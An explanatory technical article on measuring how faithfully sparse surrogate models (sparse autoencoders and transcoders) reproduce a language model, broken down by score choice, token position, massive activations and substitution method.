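# Measuring how faithful a surrogate model is by task, token position and input subgroup

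## What a surrogate model is and what an average fidelity score leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Large networks are hard to understand directly, so researchers often train a more readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate all or part of the network, and then study the surrogate. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original network's outputs or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an output.

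Researchers want their findings about a surrogate to hold for the original model, and the surrogate's fidelity is their main reason for thinking they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses the "proxy fidelity problem" with this reasoning. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal mechanisms, so a surrogate may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, and may lack some that the original has. In the survey's example, a researcher who searches a surrogate for a deception mechanism and finds none has no guarantee that the original is free of one. The usual evidence for fidelity is a single score averaged over a large sample of ordinary text.

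### The network and its parts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at one word can pick up something from an earlier word. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately: it expands the vector into a wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function there, and projects the result back down. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and after any layer it equals

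residual stream = previous residual stream + attention output + MLP output.

An MLP therefore affects the rest of the network only through the vector it adds. If we remove the MLP and add a different vector in its place, everything downstream still runs.

Many of the individual units in the MLP, called neurons, are usually thought to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the leading explanation, which is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. The surrogates below are meant to separate these directions.

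### Three kinds of sparse surrogate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector from one place in the network and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions out of a very large stock. It does this in two steps:

f = σ(E x + b), then x̂ = D f + c.

Here x is the original activation, E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training reduces both the squared difference between x and x̂ and the number of features in use. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million features.

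An SAE reconstructs the same vector that it takes in. A transcoder has the same two-step form, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output, so it stands in for a computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because tracing an SAE feature through an MLP means tracing it through many neurons, and the result holds only for one input. With transcoders, the influence of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's strength on the present input multiplied by a number that depends only on the transcoders' weights and so is the same for every input.

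Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where a(k) holds the strengths of the features that read at layer k and D(k→ℓ) is the matrix through which they write to layer ℓ. A transcoder that writes only to its own layer is a per-layer transcoder, or PLT.

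The cross-layer design makes explanations shorter because one feature can replace a chain of near-duplicate PLT features in successive layers. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. But the PLT version showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer, and the CLT version did not show this interaction. If the original network does work through such a loop, the CLT reaches the right answer by the wrong steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how far a surrogate shares the original's steps, and good reconstruction does not guarantee it.

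### Putting the surrogate into the running network

To test a reconstruction, researchers run the original network up to the part the surrogate covers, substitute the reconstruction, run the remaining layers normally, and compare the final predictions with those of the unmodified network. For an SAE, the substitution means overwriting x with x̂. For a transcoder, it means skipping the MLP and adding the transcoder's output to the residual stream.

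Researchers can replace one component of a network with its sparse reconstruction, or many at once. A replacement model swaps out many, usually all the MLPs, and leaves attention running as before. This is a much harsher test than a single swap because errors compound across layers. The features at layer 10, for example, are computed from a residual stream that already carries the errors of the nine layers below, and the surrogate was not trained on such input. Ameisen and colleagues found that a replacement model built from their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt closely, they build a local replacement model, which adds the missing error back in and so matches the original exactly on that prompt.

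A fidelity figure for one swapped layer therefore measures something different from a figure for a full replacement model, even when the two papers use the same score.

### Four basic scores

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares activations directly:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than producing the average activation every time.

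The other three scores look at the network's predictions after the swap. Loss increase uses the ordinary training loss of a language model, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss increase = loss with the surrogate − loss of the original.

KL divergence compares the two whole distributions over the next token. If P is the original's distribution and Q the surrogate's, then

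KL = sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t) ÷ Q(t)).

It is zero when the two agree completely and grows as they part. Top-1 agreement is the simplest of the four:

top-1 agreement = tokens where both have the same most likely next token ÷ all tokens scored.

FVU can be low when the predictions are poor, or high when they are good, because it ignores what later layers do with an error. Lieberum and colleagues made loss increase their primary measure partly for this reason. In their results, FVU was roughly the same for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but loss increase was consistently higher on the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because one MLP or attention output is only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it changes the total very little.

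Researchers average whichever score they choose over a sample of text, and the sample matters as much as the score. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn from the same kind of text on which they had trained the SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues used 3.2 million tokens of web text. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, scored replacement models on their own task prompts, which ask a model to store and look up facts for an AI agent. They report 98.7% top-1 agreement for the smallest network they studied, nearly double the figure Ameisen and colleagues report in *Circuit Tracing*. But Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out the easiest tokens, and the networks, surrogates and prompts also differ, so we can't tell from the two percentages which surrogate is better.

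### What the average leaves out

Some invented numbers show the trouble. Suppose a researcher swaps in a surrogate and measures the KL divergence at every token of a corpus. On 95% of tokens it is 0.02, and on the other 5% it is 1.5. The average is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.019 + 0.075 = 0.094.

No token has a KL near the average of 0.094. When the original model is certain of the next token, the KL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to that token. A KL of 0.02 then means that the surrogate gives it 98%, which is a match for most purposes, and a KL of 1.5 means 22%. The surrogate is excellent on most tokens and close to useless on one in twenty, and those few tokens contribute 80% of the total KL. A different surrogate with a KL of 0.094 at every token, equivalent to giving the right token 91% each time, would get the same average score while being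 slightly off everywhere. A researcher ought to treat the two quite differently.

The failure in that example is big enough to move the average, but often a failure is too small to do so. A corpus average weights each kind of text by how much of it the corpus holds, regardless of how much a researcher cares about the capability involved. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large public collection of text assembled from many smaller datasets, weights the score for the whole collection by the size of each dataset instead of taking a simple average of the datasets' scores. This is a sensible way to measure a language model's general quality, but a poor way to check a surrogate built to study, say, how a model does arithmetic or why it refuses a dangerous request, because such things take up very little of an ordinary corpus.

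Suppose the capability of interest occurs at one token in a thousand. Surrogate A has a KL of 0.02 on ordinary tokens and 1.5 on the tokens that matter, so its average is 0.0215, close to the 0.02 it would have without the failure. Surrogate B has a KL of 0.022 on ordinary tokens and 0 on the tokens that matter, so its average is 0.0220. Choosing the lower average selects A, which fails on the capability under study. A larger corpus doesn't help, because it only estimates the same weighted average more precisely.

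The remedy is to score named subsets separately. This approach comes from work on fairness and model documentation, where the subsets are groups of people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) recommends that developers publish results by group, by condition and by combinations of the two. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a system that has 90% accuracy because it is right on all 90 examples from one group and wrong on all 10 from another.

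### Slices, and the order of work

A slice is a named subset of tokens or prompts on which a researcher scores a surrogate's fidelity separately. Researchers can define slices in four main ways. Position is where a token sits in its context, such as first, fiftieth or ten-thousandth. Input type is the kind of text, such as code, French, a chat transcript or a deliberately garbled string. Task is what the original network has to do at that point, such as recall a fact or add two numbers. Difficulty covers how uncertain the original network is about the next token and how rare that token is.

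The four cuts overlap. Code files may run long, so a surrogate that does badly on code may be doing badly on late positions, or the reverse, and only scoring it by both at once can separate the two explanations. Some slices also have to come from outside the usual corpus. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with zero error on its training text could still have learned a function that differs from the original model's on unfamiliar inputs, and slicing familiar text more finely would not reveal this.

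To break fidelity down by task, token position or input subgroup, a researcher first picks a score that works on small slices, since a score that is reliable over a whole corpus may not be reliable on a small part of it. The researcher then slices the data, and finally tests whether the gaps between slices and the average could be due to chance. A slice with few tokens will differ from the average even if nothing is wrong there, and someone who looks at enough slices will always find a bad one.

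Barez and colleagues advise checking fidelity on the specific network and task before drawing strong conclusions from a CLT. A fidelity gap matters when the conclusion depends on the inputs or token positions where it occurs. If the claim is about how a model adds numbers in English, a poor score on French poetry probably does no harm, but a poor score on the token after the equals sign could invalidate the claim without visibly changing the corpus average.

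## Choosing a fidelity score that can be broken down

A fidelity score is easy to break down if the corpus score is the average of the slice scores, weighted by token count. KL divergence, loss increase and top-1 agreement have this property. FVU and loss recovered, a common variant of loss increase, do not, because both are ratios whose denominators change from slice to slice.

### Scores that average over tokens

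Suppose a researcher divides a corpus of N tokens into slices that do not overlap and together cover all of it, with n(s) tokens in slice s. Every token has a KL of its own, so

corpus KL = sum of all the tokens' KLs ÷ N = sum over slices of (n(s) ÷ N) × KL(s),

where KL(s) is the average KL in slice s. The same steps work for loss increase, and for top-1 agreement, which is an average of ones and zeros.

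Because the weights are token shares, the researcher can change them afterwards. If code makes up 5% of the corpus but 60% of the text in a planned study, the researcher can raise the weight for code from 0.05 to 0.60 and scale down the others so that all the weights sum to 1. This gives an estimate for the study's text without running the network again. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the study's code differs from the corpus's code.

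### The weights inside a ratio

For FVU, write E(s) for the squared error summed over the tokens of slice s, and V(s) for their summed squared distance from the corpus mean x̄. The slice's FVU is E(s) ÷ V(s), and

corpus FVU = sum of E(s) ÷ sum of V(s) = sum over slices of (V(s) ÷ V) × FVU(s),

where V is the total of all the V(s). Each slice counts in proportion to its variance, however many tokens it has. A few tokens with enormous activations can therefore dominate the FVU of a whole corpus, and massive activations at the first token often do this. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, work from OpenAI, scale every activation to length one before computing errors. This puts tokens on a more equal footing, but the score then no longer measures error in the activations that the network actually uses.

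The formula holds only if every slice uses the corpus mean as its baseline. Many people would naturally compute a slice's FVU with the slice's own mean, and this makes the denominator smaller:

V(s) with the slice's own mean = V(s) − n(s) × ‖slice mean − corpus mean‖².

Suppose a corpus consists of two slices of equal size, and every token lies at a squared distance of about 100 from the corpus mean but only about 10 from its own slice's mean. If the squared error is 2 everywhere, the corpus FVU is 0.02, but each slice has an FVU of 0.2 when computed with its own mean. That is ten times worse, even though the error is no larger on either slice than on the whole corpus. An FVU based on the slice's own mean is a reasonable measure of how well the surrogate captures the differences among tokens of that kind, but it can't be compared with the corpus FVU.

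Some evaluation code divides the error at each token by the activation's squared distance from the mean, then averages these ratios. The result can be broken down into subgroup scores weighted by token count, but a token whose activation is very close to the mean has a denominator near zero and can dominate the average.

Loss recovered compares the surrogate with a crude ablation, usually one that replaces the activation with zeros. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, uses the standard definition, which is equivalent to

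loss recovered = (ablated loss − surrogate loss) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss).

The score is 0 when the surrogate does no better than the ablation and 1 when it matches the original model. As with FVU, the corpus score is a weighted average of the slice scores. Each slice's weight is its number of tokens multiplied by its denominator, which measures how much the ablation worsens the model's performance on that slice.

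In an invented example of how this affects a breakdown, slice A might be ordinary prose and slice B a task that the original network does well.

| | Slice A | Slice B | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Original loss | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Surrogate loss | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.94 |
| Ablated loss | 10.0 | 12.5 | 10.25 |
| Loss increase | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Loss recovered | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.975 |
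| Weight in corpus loss recovered | 84% | 16% | 100% |

By loss recovered, the surrogate is excellent on A and good on B, but its loss increase is ten times larger on B. The loss on B rises from 0.5 to 1.5, which corresponds to the probability of the right token falling from about 61% to about 22%. The surrogate has therefore lost most of the ability on B that a researcher would want to study. Slice B holds a tenth of the tokens but accounts for more than half of the total loss increase (0.10 of 0.19). Loss recovered understates the problem because ablation is so destructive on B that almost anything looks good by comparison.

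Gao and colleagues describe the same problem for whole corpora, where zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4, but GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer this compute equivalent to loss recovered. It makes a single corpus figure easy to grasp, but it does not help much with slices, because the researcher would need to know how loss falls with training compute on each slice.

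A gentler ablation changes the numbers but doesn't remove the problem. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces activations with the batch average, on the grounds that zeros push the network into states it never normally enters and so exaggerate the ablation's effect. If averaging raised the loss on slice B to 5.5 instead of 12.5, loss recovered there would drop from 0.917 to 0.80 for the same surrogate. The batch average also depends on which tokens share the batch, so running the slices in separate batches gives each slice a different baseline. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also uses a ratio, dividing KL by the KL that zero ablation causes, so each slice counts in proportion to its zero-ablation KL.

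A ratio such as loss recovered can mislead on slices where ablation barely raises the loss. On a random string, for example, the original might have a loss of 9.8, the ablated network 10.0 and the surrogate 10.1. Loss recovered is then −0.5, which looks like a severe failure, though the loss increase is only 0.3. The simplest policy is to report loss increase or KL for each slice, and to print the ablated and original losses beside any loss recovered figure.

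### Why loss increases can cancel and KL cannot

At a single token, the loss increase is log P(t) − log Q(t), where t is the token that came next, P is the original model's distribution and Q is the surrogate's. It is negative whenever the surrogate gives t a higher probability than the original does, whereas the KL divergence at a token is never negative.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible and the original model gives each of them 50% at two different places in a text. The surrogate gives the correct token 80% at one place and 31.25% at the other. The loss changes are −0.47 and +0.47, which average to zero, while the KL divergences are 0.22 and 0.08, which average to 0.15. The surrogate disagrees with the original at both places, but the average loss change is the same as if they agreed.

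The loss increase and KL agree on average if the next token is a random draw from P. The expected loss increase is then the sum over t of P(t) · log(P(t) ÷ Q(t)), which is the definition of KL. Real text does not come from P, so a surrogate's predictions can differ from the original model's and fit the text better.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE that had a better loss than a standard SAE but predictions further from the original model's. At each token, the method finds the layer whose activation matters most for the prediction and substitutes the reconstruction there. On a small Llama model, with 64 active features per token, this lowered the loss by 0.20 and gave a loss recovered of 1.03, above the supposed maximum of 1. A standard SAE with the same number of active features raised the loss by 0.10. But the KL divergence from the original model's predictions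 was 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for the standard SAE.

Zeng and colleagues do not regard the high KL as a defect. They argue that the SAE removes parts of the activation that do not help the prediction, and they found that adding those parts back raised the loss by 0.33. The gain did not come from choosing the layer with knowledge of the correct next token, since the loss increase was still about −0.20 when they used the original model's top prediction instead. When they retrained the decoder with a penalty on KL, the KL fell to 98 but the advantage disappeared, with a loss increase of +0.07 and loss recovered of 0.99.

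Their account may well be right, and an SAE that improves predictions could be useful. It is still a worse stand-in for the original network, because explaining how it reaches those improved predictions would partly explain something the original does not do. A breakdown should therefore treat a loss clearly lower than the original network's on any slice as a warning.

These KL figures are probably totals per sequence. A KL of 495 per token is not believable with so low a loss, and the fine-tuning code sums KL over each sequence and divides by the number of sequences. If so, with 512 tokens per sequence, 495 is about 0.97 per token and 98 is about 0.19. When comparing slices, it is better to divide by tokens, because KL per sequence makes slices with longer sequences look worse simply because they contain more tokens.

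KL can stay small even when the loss changes a lot, because it weights each token by the original's probability for it. Suppose the original gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1%, and the surrogate gives it 0.01%. The loss rises by 2.3, but the KL may be as low as 0.001. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in the language model GPT-2 small, removed all of the head's behaviour except the part it had explained, and compared both scores token by token. It found that tokens with a KL near zero and a sizeable change in loss were more common than the reverse.

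*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* argues for KL over loss increase, since a surrogate can give the correct token exactly the original's probability while giving different probabilities to every other likely token. A commenter replied that differences on tokens that did not come next may be noise that doesn't need explaining. The author answered that KL already gives little weight to tokens to which the original assigned low probability. KL seems the better main score, with loss increase reported alongside it to catch changes on correct tokens that the original rated improbable.

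### When FVU and KL rank surrogates differently

Within one family of surrogates, FVU and KL tend to improve together. Gao and colleagues found a smooth relationship between reconstruction error and KL as they made their SAEs larger while keeping the number of active features fixed. The relationship is less consistent across different kinds of surrogate.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with a much simpler surrogate. At each token, they kept only the most active neurons of the original MLP (between 32 and 128) and set the rest to zero. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has about 10,000 neurons per layer, the pruned MLP did badly on both KL and FVU, with an FVU above 1. After they trained a single linear map to correct its output, its KL fell below that of the transcoders, but its FVU stayed substantially higher. Adding further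 correction terms improved FVU and left KL unchanged. The pattern held across the other models they tried.

The transcoders have the better FVU, but the neurons have the better KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the linear map was trained partly on KL. The Gemma 3 transcoders came from Google, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that they trained their surrogates on reconstruction error and then fine-tuned only "a select few" on KL as well. This difference may explain some of the neurons' lead. However, the linear map cannot restore information that the pruning removed, so the kept neurons must already have held most of what the later layers need.

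The two scores can diverge because FVU counts an error of a given size the same in every direction, while later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. In the post on reconstruction errors, the author replaced the residual stream in GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstruction, and separately with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation, over 2 million tokens. Squared error was therefore identical, but the SAE's reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. One explanation the author considers is that many directions don't affect the network's output, so much of a random error has no effect.

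FVU is still worth recording for each slice because, unlike KL at the output, it shows the layer where the error enters.

### Choices about the substitution

The same surrogate can get very different slice scores depending on how the researcher puts it into the network, including how many layers it replaces at once. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) compared the loss increase from replacing several layers together with the sum of the increases from replacing each alone. With ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, the joint increase was far smaller than the sum, especially when the SAEs used few features. A likely reason is that information lost from the residual stream at one layer can't be lost again at the next. Adding up a slice's single-layer scores will therefore not give its score under a full replacement.

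When SAEs replace several layers, the score also depends on what each SAE receives as input. With clean inputs, every SAE encodes the activation from an undisturbed run of the original network. With altered inputs, each SAE encodes the activation produced after the earlier substitutions, including their errors. ReSAE trains SAEs on only the part of each activation that a linear map from an earlier layer fails to predict. On Gemma 2 9B, across three choices of layers, these SAEs increased loss by 0.026 to 0.058 with clean inputs and by 0.743 to 1.093 with altered ones. Ordinary SAEs increased loss about twice as much with altered inputs, by 1.591 to 2.371.

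The choice can reverse a ranking. On Pythia-1.4B, ReSAE had the lowest loss at every sparsity level with clean inputs, but ordinary SAEs did better with altered inputs when few features were active.

A residual-stream SAE overwrites everything that earlier layers have passed on. If a researcher writes clean-input reconstructions into layers 2, 10, 18 and 26 at every token, the overwrite at layer 26 erases the effect of the other three, and the score measures only that last reconstruction. With MLP transcoders, errors accumulate in the residual stream, so the score reflects all the replaced layers.

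The choice of inputs should depend on the conclusion being tested. If a researcher treats a full replacement model as a working copy of the network, the test should use altered inputs, since the copy runs on them. A local replacement model adds the missing error back at each layer, so its transcoders receive clean inputs, and the error measured on clean inputs gives the size of its error nodes on a slice.

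Slicing the score also requires choosing which tokens to replace and which to score, because attention carries information forward and a bad reconstruction at one token can spoil the predictions at later tokens. In the GPT-2 post, the author replaced the activation at token 32 only, in 16,000 contexts, and measured KL at that token and over the tokens after it. The SAE's reconstruction raised KL more than a random error of the same size did, both at token 32 and at the tokens after it.

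Most evaluations use the surrogate on every token and then score each one, so a slice's score mixes errors made inside the slice with errors carried in from earlier text. For example, suppose a block of code follows a long English explanation, and the KL on the code tokens is 0.4 when the surrogate is used on every token but 0.1 when it is used only on the code tokens. Most of the error then seems to come from the English, and retraining the surrogate on more code might not help. If the second figure were 0.35, most of the error would seem to come from the code itself. The two sources of error can interact, so the difference between the runs is only a rough guide to how much each contributes.

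It is therefore worth rerunning the network for each slice that looks bad, with the substitution confined to that slice. Scoring the slice's own tokens shows the direct damage, and scoring the tokens after it shows the effect on the rest of the text. Evaluations also differ in which tokens they leave out. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski discarded the first two positions of every sequence. It helps to say whether the surrogate still replaced the excluded tokens, because if it did, their errors still reach the scored tokens.

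### What to save

All these scores come from a few numbers per token, so a researcher can save one row for each token and define the slices later. The rows should hold the parts of each ratio instead of the ratio itself. For FVU, these are the squared error and the squared distance from the mean, and for loss recovered, they are the three losses. Computing the corpus mean of the activations in a first pass gives every slice the same baseline. With 3.2 million tokens and 20 four-byte numbers per token, the table takes about 256 megabytes. Each row also needs a document identifier, because tokens from one document are not independent and confidence intervals have to allow for that.

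| Column | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Document identifier, position in context, token | Slicing by position and grouping tokens by document |
| Text source, language, format, task label | Slicing by input type and task |
| Original loss and surrogate loss | Loss increase, with its sign |
| KL divergence, original to surrogate | Main fidelity score |
| Most likely next token in each model | Top-1 agreement |
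| Original's entropy (how spread out its prediction is) and top probability | Slicing by difficulty |
| Squared error, for each replaced layer | Numerator of FVU |
| Squared distance from the corpus mean, for each replaced layer | Denominator of FVU |
| Ablated loss and type of ablation | Loss recovered, if anyone needs it |
| Layers replaced, and clean or altered inputs | Keeping different kinds of run apart |
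| Whether the surrogate replaced this token | Separating errors made here from errors carried in |

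## Breaking fidelity down by token position

Every row of the saved table has a token position, so a researcher can score a surrogate by position without labelling anything or running the network again. Most published breakdowns show an SAE's reconstruction error rising early in a context and then levelling off. The first token and a few others with very large activations behave differently from the rest.

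### How error changes along a context

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found later tokens harder to reconstruct, but they used contexts of only 64 tokens. Lieberum and colleagues measured the error over 1,024 tokens, using SAEs with about 131,000 features at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At all three sites they tested, the error started near zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it then rose slowly and was essentially flat after 100 tokens. For the residual stream, it levelled off more gradually. For MLP outputs, it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do a lot of local processing, such as recognising short word sequences. The curves had similar shapes for other models, layers and SAE sizes.

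The effect on the network's predictions is much less clear. Lieberum and colleagues also plotted loss increase by position and found it too noisy to read with confidence, though it seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens, mainly with residual-stream SAEs. The noise isn't surprising, since their 2,048 test sequences give only 2,048 tokens per position. If the loss change had a standard deviation of 1 across tokens, each position's average would have a standard error of about 0.02, which could hide a real difference between neighbouring positions.

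*AdaptiveK* (2025), by contrast, reports nearly constant reconstruction quality across positions for an SAE that sets its number of active features according to how complex the context is. The cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, which measures how closely the two vectors' directions match, stayed between 0.954 and 0.957. The share of an activation's squared length that lies outside the reconstruction's direction is 1 minus the squared cosine, so it ran from 8.4% to 9.0%, a slightly wider range but still a small change. Position may have little effect on an SAE that can use more features on complex contexts, and a flat stretch in the middle of a context would also be expected from the Gemma curves.

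### Why later tokens are harder

Gao and colleagues suggested that the residual stream holds more features at later positions. At the first word of a document, the network has little information beyond the word itself. Five hundred words later, it may also represent the topic, the language, who is speaking and what they want.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured this build-up in two language models. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, which is roughly how many independent ways the activations vary from one text to another. This dimension rose steadily with position, while that of an artificial signal with no dependence on position stayed nearly flat. They also approximated each token's activation as a combination of the activations before it, which explained up to 80% of the variance when 500 earlier tokens were available.

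A standard SAE encodes each token separately, without using that history, and its training objective assumes that the same degree of sparsity suits every position. If the SAE always uses 64 features and a late token needs 100, the reconstruction has to leave out part of the activation.

A fixed number of active features per token can't be the whole explanation, though, because the SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues can use a different number at each token and their error still rose. Their training penalizes every active feature equally at all positions, so the SAE can use more features on a late token but probably still drops many weak ones.

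More direct evidence comes from Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested whether features active at an earlier token could help reconstruct a later one, using standard SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For each gap between the two tokens, they fitted one weight per feature, added the weighted earlier features to the reconstruction, and measured the error on held-out text. Adding these features reduced the error, but by less as the gap grew. The benefit disappeared when the earlier features came from shuffled documents.

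So part of what the SAE misses at a token is information that its own features picked up earlier in the same document. The experiment pools all positions, so it does not show how much of the rise in error along the context this explains. It does suggest caution when studying something the network carries over a long stretch, such as an instruction given 2,000 tokens earlier, because token-by-token SAEs are most likely to lose that kind of information.

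### The first token

In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found, using FVU, that the first token was by far the easiest to reconstruct. But at most layers, substituting the reconstruction damaged the prediction at the first token significantly more than at other tokens.

The first token's residual stream vector is typically more than ten times as long as those of other tokens, except in the early layers and the final one. The usual explanation is that the huge activation marks the first token as an attention sink. An attention head's weights over the tokens so far must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to often puts its weight on the first token. The activation there is much the same regardless of the text, so a single feature can capture most of it. In the GPT-2 SAEs, one feature's largest activations always fell on the first token, usually with a strength between 14.6 and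 14.8.

A good reconstruction can then give a bad prediction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary token's activation has a squared length of 1 and the SAE gets 10% of that wrong, for a squared error of 0.1. The first token's activation is ten times as long, so its squared length is 100. If the SAE gets only 2% of that wrong, the squared error is 2, twenty times the error on the ordinary token and twice that token's squared length. The later layers mainly need the large component for attention, but the first token's own prediction depends on the small remainder, which an error of that size can overwhelm. Gao and colleagues suspect that the network removes the large component near the final layer, which would leave the error behind.

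On this account, the SAE preserves the information at the first token that later positions use, but loses the information the model uses to predict the second token. Few researchers care what a model predicts after one word, so this error may not matter, but it still raises the average KL. Suppose the KL is 2 at the first token and 0.1 everywhere else. The average is then 0.13 with 64-token contexts and 0.10 with 1,024-token contexts, so the same SAE scores almost 30% worse when the evaluator cuts the text into shorter pieces.

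### Massive activations

The first token is the best-known case of a massive activation, and the distortion that such activations cause in FVU can be extreme. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models and found that a single direction often accounted for most of the variance, with shares from 70% to 99.9%. They call everything outside that direction the content, and split the score in two:

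total FVU = w × FVU along the dominant direction + (1 − w) × content FVU,

where w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. The SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

content FVU ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained, so the usual score understated the content error by a factor of about 890.

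Leaving out the first position fixes this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the dominant direction's share falls from 97% to 3%, but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it stays at 99.7%. Findings on a related model suggest why. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, report that the second half of Qwen3-8B sometimes has another massive activation besides the one at the first token. On text from The Pile it is usually at a digit, and on Wikipedia text it is at the first content token after a short opening token.

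In that work, massive activations made the score misleadingly bad. The SAEs reconstructed them poorly, and in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. The average can therefore make an SAE look better or worse than it is, depending on how well the SAE reconstructs a tiny group of tokens that most studies don't examine.

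Cagnetta and Acevedo discard any special start-of-text token, then exclude tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the layer's median. This removed at most 0.4% of tokens in four of their five models and 0.9% in the fifth. It changed the explained variance by less than 0.03 everywhere except in Qwen3-8B. The exact threshold mattered little, because there was a wide gap in squared length between the excluded tokens and the rest.

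This affects some released SAEs much more than others. Delisle and Tan compared content FVU with total FVU for several public collections. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for the first Gemma Scope, a collection on Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It was 1.49 for a Pythia collection, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope.

Much of the difference comes from how the developers prepared the activations. The ratio for one GPT-2 SAE was 1.03 with activations scaled to length one, the input format for OpenAI's SAEs, but 10.9 in the original space. Qwen Scope's developers removed activations of extreme length before training. When Delisle and Tan did the same for the evaluation, dropping about 0.8% of tokens, the ratios for the layers they tested fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. Qwen Scope's FVU over all tokens therefore describes very little of the text.

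Massive activations also take up an SAE's capacity. On the affected tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features to reconstruct the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output, content error fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. In GPT-2, about 84% of the improvement came from ordinary tokens, so the few affected tokens had been making the SAE worse on ordinary ones.

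### Special tokens and chat templates

Some tokens have a fixed role whatever the text is about. Many models begin the context with a start-of-sequence token, and chat models use a template of marker tokens to show where the user's turn begins and where the model's reply should start. These tokens sit at predictable positions, and surrogates often have little or no training on them.

Lieberum and colleagues, for example, excluded start, end and padding tokens from both the training and the scoring of their SAEs. For the SAEs they trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they wrapped ordinary documents in the chat template but discarded the activations at the markers that open the user's turn. Those activations were much larger than the rest and identical in every document. This is a sensible way to train an SAE, but substituting the SAE at those markers applies it to inputs it wasn't trained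 on, and attention can carry the resulting error to every later token.

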